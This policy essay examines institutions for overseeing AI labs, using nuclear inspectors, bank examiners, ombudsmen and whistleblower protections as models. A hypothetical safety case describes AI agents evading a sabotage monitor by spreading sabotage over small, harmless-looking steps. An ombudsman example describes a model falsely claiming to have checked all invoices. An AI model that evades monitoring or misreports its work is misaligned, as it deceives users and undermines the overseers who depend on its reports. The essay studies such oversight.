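The timing made opponents suspicious. The DOE and the state were fighting over whether WIPP should take highly radioactive sludge from three other sites. The group had held a workshop on some of that waste in March but closed before it could finish the report. WIPP's recertification, which happens every five years, had also just begun. Tom Udall, who represented New Mexico in Congress, said the DOE had "never really liked the EEG or its independence", according to *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*, a news item from anti-nuclear campaigners. Bill Richardson, the state's governor and a former energy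 secretary, also defended the group.

The mismanagement charge and the suspicions could both be right. But the DOE could have addressed any problems with the accounts by asking for an audit or new managers, instead of ending the funding, which also got rid of its critic.

In February 2014 a drum burst underground at WIPP and released radiation, which closed the repository for almost three years. An air monitor near the waste detected the leak and triggered a switch to filtered ventilation, so little escaped. The group had criticised the air monitoring for years, and by 1998 the DOE had moved the monitors that trigger the filters from the top of the exhaust shaft to the area where workers were placing waste. Nobody can know whether the group would have caught the bad drum, but its earlier work probably made the accident less serious.

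The group survived for 26 years on DOE funding, so being paid by its target did not make it useless, but the DOE could end the payments on its own. A levy collected by someone else would have helped, as would an endowment like the one Indiana uses to pay intervenors. Indiana's endowment began in 1997 with $3 million from a settlement over an abandoned nuclear plant, and it spends roughly what it earns each year. A six-person team of AI critics, estimated earlier to cost $4 million a year, would need a $100 million endowment if the fund paid out 4% annually.

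### A funded critic in an AI case

Suppose a law requires a lab to file a safety case 60 days before releasing a new generation of models. The lab claims that its agents are safe because a monitoring system caught 98% of their attempts at sabotage in tests. An independent board gives a group of critics $300,000, most of it in advance, to argue against release.

The critics ask for the test records and find that every test lasted less than an hour, although customers will leave the agents working for days. They argue that an agent could spread sabotage over many small steps that each look harmless. The lab responds by running longer tests, in which the monitor catches only 70% of sabotage attempts. The official deciding the case allows the release but limits how long the agents can work unsupervised, and explains the decision in writing. The critics get their final payment whether or not the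 official agrees with them.

The critics might exaggerate, since the board pays them to object. The lab could answer them and question their experts, which is an advantage of a hearing over a published critique. Hearings take time, and one person interviewed by Westbrook and colleagues complained that inexperienced intervenors "slow everything down". Holding hearings only for new generations of models, with a fixed end date, would limit the delay. Parties in utility cases often settle, and the critics and the lab could likewise agree in private to drop an embarrassing point. The critics should have to publish their objections before any settlement.

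Three parts of this example are missing for AI labs today, and the first is a formal proceeding. A California utility has to answer its opponents because it can't raise its rates until the CPUC agrees, whereas an AI lab can usually release a model without answering anyone. The US government's voluntary pre-release reviews might give opponents a chance to object, but the rules are secret and outsiders can't take part.

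There is also no suitable decision-maker. Britain's AI Security Institute can find a fault but can't stop a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model, but the case would start with a referral from an IVO that the lab had chosen.

Finally, critics have no right to see the evidence. In the T-Mobile case, the groups opposing the deal received thousands of pages of confidential data on condition that they kept it secret. Without a similar right, the critics in the example would have known about the 98% but not about the length of the tests.

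A critic can work from the public text of a lab's specification, but the lab can ignore the criticism because it isn't asking anyone to approve the document. Requiring the lab to publish the critic's objections with the specification might be unconstitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that California could not force a utility to mail a consumer group's newsletter with its bills.

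## Inspectorates with a right of entry

An inspectorate is a standing public body with a legal right to enter, look and report. Its permanent staff can demand documents and decide when to visit, so they can collect their own evidence, while critics at a hearing can use only what somebody lets them see. An embedded evaluator at an AI lab may see many of the same things as an inspector, but only with the lab's agreement.

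### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978. According to the NRC, they visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the owner has fixed earlier problems. The NRC publishes the inspectors' assessments every quarter.

Under a federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, a nuclear plant's owner must give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have passed identity, security and radiation checks. The owner must also provide an office, and plant staff must not tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators similar "employee-like access", but nuclear plants are legally required to provide it.

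The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reports that there were 94 reactors at 55 plants in January 2026. Specialists from regional offices also visit. The inspectors at each site should work at least 50 hours a year at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times the plant can't predict.

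The NRC at first planned to move resident inspectors every five years to keep them objective. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had doubts about a fixed limit. It noted in an early report that a move left an inspector $7,700 out of pocket on average, and that many might resign. The NRC (1997) reported that the five-year limit seemed to have helped objectivity, but the agency was already preparing to try seven years. The limit is now ten years. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the commissioners approved the latest increase because they were struggling to fill the posts.

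The NRC also has rules for the sort of friendships that worry Chiodo. It discourages residents from going to social events with plant staff, and residents must tell their managers about any earlier relationships. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, they spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and their managers assess their objectivity in every annual review. An inspector can fail that assessment by being hostile or friendly. Managers also ask the plant for feedback, which protects it from an unfair inspector but gives inspectors a reason to be agreeable.

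### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of carbon steel, down to the thin stainless steel liner. The liner held, so there was no accident. A team from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found signs of the corrosion going back to at least 1998.

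The resident inspector had seen some of those signs. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reproduces a photograph, shown to the inspector in 2000, of rust and boric acid on the vessel. GAO concluded that NRC inspectors had neither recognised how important such evidence was nor fully passed it on. The NRC also considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

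In late 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant run about six more weeks before an inspection for cracks. The agency's inspector general, an independent official who investigates it from inside, concluded that staff had allowed this largely out of concern about the cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. Nine days later the NRC's chairman replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), accepting part of one finding and calling the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC was more receptive to its own task force. Senior managers endorsed 49 of its 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

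Davis-Besse is a warning about inspecting good performers less, and the NRC has decided to do that across the country. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38% (NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). A site that got about 2,000 hours a year will get roughly 1,240. Commissioner Weaver defends the cut on the grounds that unplanned shutdowns and serious findings have become rarer since 2000 (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). The argument is reasonable, and the NRC is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. But inspectors produce the findings, so fewer inspections could make a plant's record look better without making the plant safer.

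In a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked the NRC what decline in performance would make it restore a requirement it had dropped. Weaver's comments allow for more inspection after "a significant decline" but do not define one.

### Examiners inside banks

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The largest American banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year. Examiners can demand a bank's records and question its staff under oath, but most of what they find stays secret. A single examination can occupy a team of up to a dozen for six to twelve weeks (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025).

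Bank examiners have a good deal of power but no precise standard to apply. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, points out that Congress has never specified how safe they should make banks. Examiners therefore have wide discretion, and people can blame them for almost any failure. An inspector at an AI lab would be in the same position until somebody decided how much risk was acceptable.

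The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the biggest banks, has had well-documented trouble with deference. After the 2008 crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs who had secretly recorded her colleagues. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

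Other failures had more ordinary causes. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its Chief Investment Office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that a New York Fed team had recommended a full examination of that office in 2009, but nobody carried it out. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act.

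### Unannounced prison inspections

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Prisons inspects every prison in England and Wales, nearly always without warning. Inspectors carry keys, survey the prisoners and talk to them in private. The inspectorate judges each prison against its own published criteria, called *Expectations*, so a prison can follow all the prison service's rules and still get a very critical report. The auditors in the White House accord cannot set their own criteria in this way.

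Since November 2017 the chief inspector has been able to issue an "urgent notification" about a prison in serious trouble. He writes to the justice secretary within seven days of the inspection and publishes the letter. The minister then has 28 days to reply publicly with a plan. The deadline comes from an agreement between the two offices, not from an Act of Parliament.

In August 2018 the chief inspector sent an urgent notification about Birmingham prison, which the security company G4S ran under contract, and the government took over the prison within days. The minister has to respond to these letters, but the response may not fix the problems. Bedford prison received one in 2018 and another in 2023.

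The inspectorate's weak point is its dependence on the justice ministry, which runs the prisons and provides most of the inspectorate's money. Ministers also choose the chief inspector. In 2014 the chief inspector, Nick Hardwick, learned that he would have to reapply if he wanted to stay. He declined, saying that he could not be independent of someone he was asking for a job.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

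The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not regulate most of the sites where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee them. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The Board can investigate and hold hearings, but it cannot fine the department or close a plant.

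The Board's main power is to make recommendations that the Energy Secretary has to answer. The Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject each one, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. If the Secretary accepts, a plan for carrying out the recommendation is due within another 90 days. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation and the Board reaffirms it, the Secretary has to explain the final decision to Congress.

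A duty to respond to recommendations would suit criticism of an AI specification. Nobody can prove that Claude's constitution gives too much weight to one value, so an order to change it would be hard to justify. But a board could recommend a change and require Anthropic to accept or reject it with reasons. The duty might face a First Amendment challenge, because it would fall on a private company instead of a cabinet secretary. The law could reduce that risk by having the company reply to the board, which would publish the reply.

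In May 2018 the DOE issued an order that restricted the Board's access to some facilities and to documents the department considered preliminary. GAO later found that parts of the order were inconsistent with the law that set up the Board. Nineteen months after the order, in December 2019, Congress restored the Board's access by amending the law to give it "prompt and unfettered access". The amendment also confirmed that the Board's job included protecting workers at the sites. The DOE replaced the order the following June.

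### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before it can carry passengers, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed the employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf, and it paid their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016,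 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing misled the FAA about what MCAS could do, but delegation was also a cause. The FAA had left much of the checking to people whose careers depended on Boeing. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but it required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

An AI inspectorate would be tempted to delegate too, because the labs employ most of the experts. It could safely let lab staff run tests if its own inspectors chose some of the tests and repeated a sample. Nuclear security, by contrast, is moving away from tests led by inspectors. By 2028 plant owners will lead the mock attacks on their own sites while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

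### The dismissal of inspectors general

Most large American agencies have an inspector general like the one who investigated the NRC. A president may dismiss most of them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 without doing either. Eight sued. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

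The 30-day notice period therefore did little to protect these officials. It might have protected them better if the law had kept them in office, with full access, until the period ended. That would at least have given them time to finish a report and Congress time to object.

### Which safeguards matter

**Tenure.** An inspector should serve a single fixed, non-renewable term. Hardwick's case shows why renewal is a problem, and the inspectors general show that the law also needs a remedy for unlawful dismissal. Several members with staggered terms are harder to replace at once than a single director, though a president might still try to remove them. Trump removed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a public reason.

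**Budget.** The NRC recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, but it still cut its inspections. According to an instruction to staff, it also wants regional inspectors to be ready for licensing work as its focus shifts "from oversight to licensing". A secure income does not protect inspections if the agency can spend it on other work, so the law should set a minimum number of inspection hours.

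Rotating inspectors can't prevent capture that sets in within weeks, as Beim's examiner saw, because no sensible limit on postings is that short. Rotation helps more with long friendships, and it brings in people who haven't got used to a site's problems. To limit the loss of knowledge, the NRC can send a new resident inspector up to a year before the old one leaves. AI inspectors could overlap in the same way, perhaps on three-year postings. With five labs, an inspector who worked at each in turn would be away from the first for 12 years.

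Inspectors should never depend on the inspected company for their salaries, as those at Boeing did. They also need to be paid enough to stay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays its resident inspectors on a special scale and offers bonuses for staying and relocating, and Congress has exempted the main banking agencies from the ordinary federal pay scale. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule, and probably higher pay to compensate for the restriction.

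Labs should have to answer an inspectorate's findings by a public deadline. At Silicon Valley Bank, warnings accumulated in private, and a public deadline would have made them harder to ignore, although Bedford shows that a lab could reply promptly and change very little. Serious findings should also go to somebody who can order a lab to stop. The inspectorate could keep that power itself, but the NRC's experience at Davis-Besse suggests that an agency deciding on a costly shutdown may start worrying about the company's finances.

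None of these would have made the inspector at Davis-Besse recognise what was in the photograph. That takes training and a second person looking at the same evidence.

### Inspecting an AI lab

A resident inspector at an AI lab would spend most days on records and meetings. The inspector could look at:

- which training runs had started, and what staff had changed since the day before
- alerts from the system that monitors the lab's own AI agents, and how quickly anyone responded
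- requests to switch off a safeguard or give an agent wider permissions, and who approved them
- results of tests for dangerous capabilities, including those the lab did not plan to publish
- the arguments for and against releasing a model

The inspector would then compare all this with what the lab had published. If the lab had promised in its safety framework to run a test before a certain stage of training, the inspector could check whether it had done so. The inspector could check the promises about training in OpenAI's Model Spec in the same way. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments might soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access.

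The nuclear and banking models give a rough idea of the staff required. Keeping one inspector on site throughout every working day takes about 2,000 hours a year, so each speciality needs at least two inspectors if each works 1,500 hours. With three specialities, such as training, security and safety testing, a lab would need six resident inspectors. If a visiting team of 12 also examined each lab for eight weeks twice a year, that would add 192 person-weeks of work, or about five more full-time inspectors.

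Five labs would then need 55 inspectors. Another 15 people could manage them, handle legal work and repeat some of their tests, for a total of 70. At the earlier estimate of $4 million for a team of six, the inspectorate would cost about $47 million a year, compared with the $10 million that the American testing centre gets.

METR also has six employees at Anthropic, but their legal position would be very different from that of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Amodei's offer in September, but no law makes the access permanent. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced its Superalignment unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. If Anthropic ended its arrangement, METR could complain in public but could not insist on coming back. A nuclear plant that shut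 out its inspectors would be breaking federal rules and could lose its licence.

Deceiving a federal inspector also carries more legal risk than deceiving METR. Anyone who knowingly lies to a federal official about something material can go to prison for up to five years. Lying to METR could breach a contract or mislead investors, but it is not a crime in itself. Federal law also keeps officials out of matters in which they have a financial interest, but that law does not cover METR's employees.

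Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, so he does not think a voluntary promise is enough for the industry. Ough suggests that the promise may still help keep legislators away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it proposed slowing that race down. Amodei's motives would matter much less with an inspectorate, because its access would not depend on them.

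### The case against

Cost is the weakest objection to an inspectorate. Even if the true figure is far above the estimated $47 million, it would be tiny compared with what the labs spend. The burden on the labs' staff might be a bigger problem, because answering questions from 11 inspectors could take a lot of their time.

Finding 70 suitable people would be much harder. The NRC has placed resident inspectors for almost half a century and trains them itself, yet it still had to extend their postings because it could not fill them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* also quotes a survey in which 19% felt that the agency did not properly consider expertise when assigning residents to sites. If an AI inspectorate hired quickly, it would probably take staff from METR, Apollo and the government institutes, leaving fewer outsiders to check its work. It would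 do better to start with two residents at each lab and grow as it trained more.

Another objection is that government moves too slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. But a right of entry doesn't go out of date as detailed technical rules would, and an inspectorate that writes its own criteria, as the prisons inspectorate does, can revise them without a new law. The drawback is the wide discretion that Tarullo describes, and a lab could fairly complain if inspectors changed their minds about what was safe halfway through a training run.

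The most serious objection is that inspectors would give the state permanent access to very powerful systems. Each inspector is another person a foreign spy could recruit. The government could also misuse what its inspectors learned, for instance to help the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. Congress could forbid inspectors to share information with officials who buy AI or set military policy, and could make the inspectorate answer to a bipartisan board. These protections would work only if the government obeyed them, and the dismissal of the inspectors general gives reason to doubt that it would.

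American labs could also challenge a right of entry in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. It has made exceptions for a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, but not yet for AI. Inspectors could get a warrant for a single visit without suspecting a crime, but a warrant to station an inspector in the lab all year would be harder to justify. Frontier labs don't need a licence to operate, so resident inspectors can't be made a condition of one, as they are for nuclear plants.

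## Ombudsmen and complaints from staff and users

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints and recommends or orders remedies. Unlike inspectors, who choose what to look at, an ombudsman usually has to wait for somebody to complain. Sweden created the office in its 1809 constitution to watch over public officials, and its parliament elected the first ombudsman in 1810. An ombudsman for AI could hear from the labs' own staff and the millions of people who use their models, whom other reviewers rarely ask.

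### How an ombudsman handles a complaint

1. A person complains to the organisation, and goes to the ombudsman if the reply is late or unsatisfactory. British financial firms normally have eight weeks to reply.
2. The ombudsman checks jurisdiction, which means whether the law covers this organisation and this kind of complaint, and whether the complaint arrived in time.
3. The ombudsman demands the files and hears both sides.
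4. The ombudsman decides whether the organisation did something wrong and whether that harmed the person.
5. The ombudsman recommends or orders a remedy, such as an apology or compensation.
6. If many people complain about the same thing, the ombudsman looks for a common cause or alerts a regulator.

In January 2024, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service published decisions upholding two complaints about car loans that let the dealer earn more by charging a higher interest rate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the lenders, then paused the handling of similar complaints and investigated the whole market. It published the final terms of a compensation scheme in March 2026. By then the ombudsman expected to have about 92,900 of these complaints waiting, according to its *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget*.

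### Recommendations and binding awards

Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates government departments, and Parliament funds the office. Members of the public must complain through an MP. The ombudsman has the same power as a High Court judge to demand documents and question witnesses, but can only recommend a remedy. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 each for women born in the 1950s, because the pensions department had been slow to tell them that their pension age was rising. That December the government apologised but refused to pay.

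The Financial Ombudsman Service has more power over banks and insurers. It can award a customer more than £400,000, and the firm has to pay if the customer accepts. A customer who rejects the decision can still sue, but the firm has no ordinary right of appeal.

Binding awards would suit complaints from people who lost money because a model broke its lab's published rules. Recommendations like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board would better suit objections to the rules themselves.

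### What case fees do

The financial industry funds the Financial Ombudsman Service through a levy, set at £86 million for 2026/27, and case fees, which provide about two thirds of the service's income. A firm pays £680 per case after an annual allowance of £2,000. It owes this fee whether it wins or loses if the customer has no paid representative.

A bank that has used up its allowance and faces a claim for £300 would therefore save £380 by paying the claim, even if it was certain to win. This gives banks a reason to settle complaints quickly, but it also helps people who bring weak claims in bulk. In April 2025 the ombudsman began to charge claims companies and other professional representatives. If the customer loses, the representative pays £260 and the firm's fee falls to £500. If the customer wins, the representative pays £80 and the firm's fee is unchanged. The ombudsman collects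 £760 either way, so it gains nothing by favouring one side.

Professional representatives brought 152,800 complaints in 2024/25, half of the total, according to ABCUL, which represents British credit unions. The ombudsman expects only 13,500 of the 199,000 new complaints in 2026/27 to come from them. Firms are pleased, but some consumer groups worry that vulnerable people who need help will no longer complain.

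Charging AI labs a fee for each ombudsman case could hide the faults an ombudsman ought to find. A lab that owed £680 per case would refund a £20 subscription to avoid one, and the ombudsman might never see that thousands of users had the same problem. The law should therefore require labs to record the complaints they settle and let the ombudsman read those records.

Cost is another difficulty. If one in 10,000 of a lab's 500 million users complained to the ombudsman each year, it would receive 50,000 cases. At the Financial Ombudsman Service's average of £991 a case, these would cost about £50 million, more than the earlier estimate for a whole inspectorate. An AI ombudsman would have to reject most complaints early and keep those in which a model seemed to have broken a published rule.

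### The dispute over the Financial Ombudsman Service

The British government wants to narrow the Financial Ombudsman Service's discretion. The law requires the ombudsman to decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*, a minister complained that in a small but significant minority of cases the ombudsman acts as a "quasi-regulator", because its decisions in effect set minimum standards for firms.

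The government set out its plans in *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (March 2026). If a firm had met the relevant FCA rules, the ombudsman would have to find it had acted fairly. The ombudsman would also have to consult the FCA about ambiguous rules and refer issues that might affect the whole industry. The Treasury would appoint the ombudsman's chair and approve the choice of chief ombudsman, which would bring the office closer to ministers.

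Most of those who responded to the government supported the new test. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wanted changes quickly and warned in its *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2025) that delay would raise costs and harm consumers. Some consumer groups doubted that the current test caused enough problems to justify the change, and feared that the ombudsman would lose the freedom to tailor decisions to individual circumstances. Some firms asked for a right of appeal, while consumer groups insisted that referrals to the FCA must not become one.

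The bill was still going through Parliament in August, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet* (2026). The ombudsman is also changing its own procedures. It will register complaints before investigating them and gain new powers to dismiss some cases, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026).

The government's test would work much worse for AI. The FCA writes the rules for banks, but a lab writes its own specification, so it could win more cases by promising less, as with the Illinois audits. But the firms have a point about predictability, since a lab could not easily prepare for what an ombudsman might later consider fair. A sensible compromise would be for the ombudsman to decide individual complaints by the published specification and criticise the specification itself in separate recommendations.

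### From one complaint to a systemic finding

Suppose a lab's specification forbids its model from claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't. A bookkeeper asks the model to check 400 invoices against a company's bank records. The model reports that all 400 match, but its activity log shows that it opened only 250. The lab calls this a rare mistake and offers her a free month, so she goes to the ombudsman.

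The ombudsman confirms that the rule was in force that day, then demands the full log, the exact model version and any hidden instructions from the company whose app she was using. Nothing in these records explains the false report. The ombudsman finds that the model broke the rule and orders the lab to pay for the hours she spent redoing the work.

Forty similar complaints arrive over six months. The ombudsman demands the lab's own tests of the rule and hires an outside team to give the same version of the model 1,000 tasks like the bookkeeper's. The model falsely reports success in 60 of them, a failure rate of 6% (95% confidence interval roughly 4.5% to 7.5%). The lab had reported a rate below 1% in its system card, but its tests used no more than 20 documents at a time. The ombudsman publishes this finding and recommends that the lab correct the system card and add longer tasks to its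 tests.

The bookkeeper's log could not have supported that wider finding. Models answer partly at random, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. Even a very reliable model that broke the rule only once in 100,000 tasks would break it 1,000 times a week if it handled 100 million tasks in that time. A convincing complaint can therefore arise from the behavior of either a good model or a bad one.

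Someone who wants to embarrass a lab can also keep trying. If a model fails independently once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 700 attempts is

*1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%*

A screenshot of one failure does not show any other attempts. It may also leave out earlier messages that provoked the answer, and it is easy to fake. Even 40 genuine complaints are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other users had the same problem without noticing. The ombudsman can still use the complaints to decide what to test.

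A single complaint can expose a fault in the specification's text, even if the fault rarely comes up. Suppose the lab replies that the app's maker had told the model to report only good news, and that the specification requires models to obey app makers. The ombudsman would then have found two conflicting rules and could recommend that the lab state which takes priority.

The bookkeeper has no such ombudsman today. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but the problem with her invoices would not qualify. The EU AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the European Commission's AI Office about the model's maker. Neither law lets an ordinary user file a complaint simply because a model broke its lab's specification.

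### Legal protection for staff

Users see only the models that a lab releases, while staff also know about training, internal tests and warnings that managers ignored. Staff who talk about these things may lose their jobs. SB 53 protects some of them, as does the EU's general directive on whistleblowers, which has covered breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
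| People it protects | Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| Subject of the report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the Act |
| Official channel | California's attorney general or a federal authority | A national authority or the AI Office, which has an anonymous online form |
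| Channel inside the company | At the largest developers, an anonymous process with monthly updates | A confidential process, with a reply within about three months |

SB 53 also protects employees who report to a manager or to a colleague with the authority to investigate. European staff can go public in some cases, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

SB 53 could help an employee who knew that a safety claim was false, because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It would do little for an employee who found that a model often flattered users in breach of its specification, because flattery would almost never meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is the same as the FRONTIER Act's.

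Neither law names outside evaluators among the people to whom staff may safely report. An employee who takes a concern to METR without the lab's permission may therefore have no special protection.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the same investigation.

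OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published details of what it believes each researcher did.

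Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They argued that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they were at the time.

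Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission for recruiting work, had asked the IT department to remove the access, and told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. By the letter's account, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

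Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Korbak may have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may have left that rule unclear until it wanted to enforce it. An ombudsman could find out by reading his messages to METR and the policy in force when he sent them, and by checking whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from other people. The ombudsman could then publish a conclusion without revealing secrets. The three researchers had no such official to turn to, so they wrote to OpenAI's committees after losing their jobs.

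Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has not stopped, and it included METR in its November programme. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to see, but an employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job may well be more guarded with the next evaluator. Even if employees are frank, the public may not learn what they said. Apollo's terms at OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, let it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

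### Harms that nobody reports

An ombudsman hears about a problem only if someone notices it, knows who is responsible and thinks it is worth reporting. A user may be delighted with a model that flattered them into a bad decision, and a company may run software for years before discovering a security hole that a model left in it. A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a model follows its specification. For catastrophic risks, users could have nothing to report until the harm has already happened.

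The European Ombudsman and the public services ombudsmen in Wales and Northern Ireland can open an inquiry without a complaint, but Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman cannot. An AI ombudsman with this power could look for faults that users cannot see, though it would then need much of the staff and access that an inspectorate needs.

Staff can complain about more of a lab's internal work than users can, but they can report only what they have noticed. For instance, employees could not have reported the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring system unless they already knew about them.

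## What access a critic needs

How much an ombudsman, an inspector or a hired reviewer needs to see depends on what they are trying to show. A philosopher looking for contradictions in Claude's constitution needs only the text, which is free. Someone who suspects that a lab left a bad result out of a risk report may need the test records and a private talk with the people who ran the test.

Refuting a claim usually takes less access than confirming it. One genuine transcript of a deception is enough to disprove a lab's claim that its model never deceives users, which even a million honest transcripts would not prove. An adversarial reviewer can therefore do useful work with access that would be far too limited for a certifier.

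### Attacking a specification

A critic can look for contradictions by inventing cases in which two rules demand different things, and for gaps by inventing cases that no rule covers. In October 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues, from Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere, automated much of this work in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*:

1. They started from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as honesty or efficiency.
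2. They paired the values and had AI models write over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair.
3. They sent the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. They scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and picked out the requests on which the models disagreed most.

The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests. Disagreement can be a sign of a bad rule, because models that learned from the same clear rule should mostly do the same thing. Zhang and colleagues checked this with five OpenAI models and the published Model Spec, and found that frequent violations of the Spec were 5 to 13 times as common on the requests that caused high disagreement. Some of these requests exposed conflicts, such as between assuming that users mean well and refusing to help with something dangerous.

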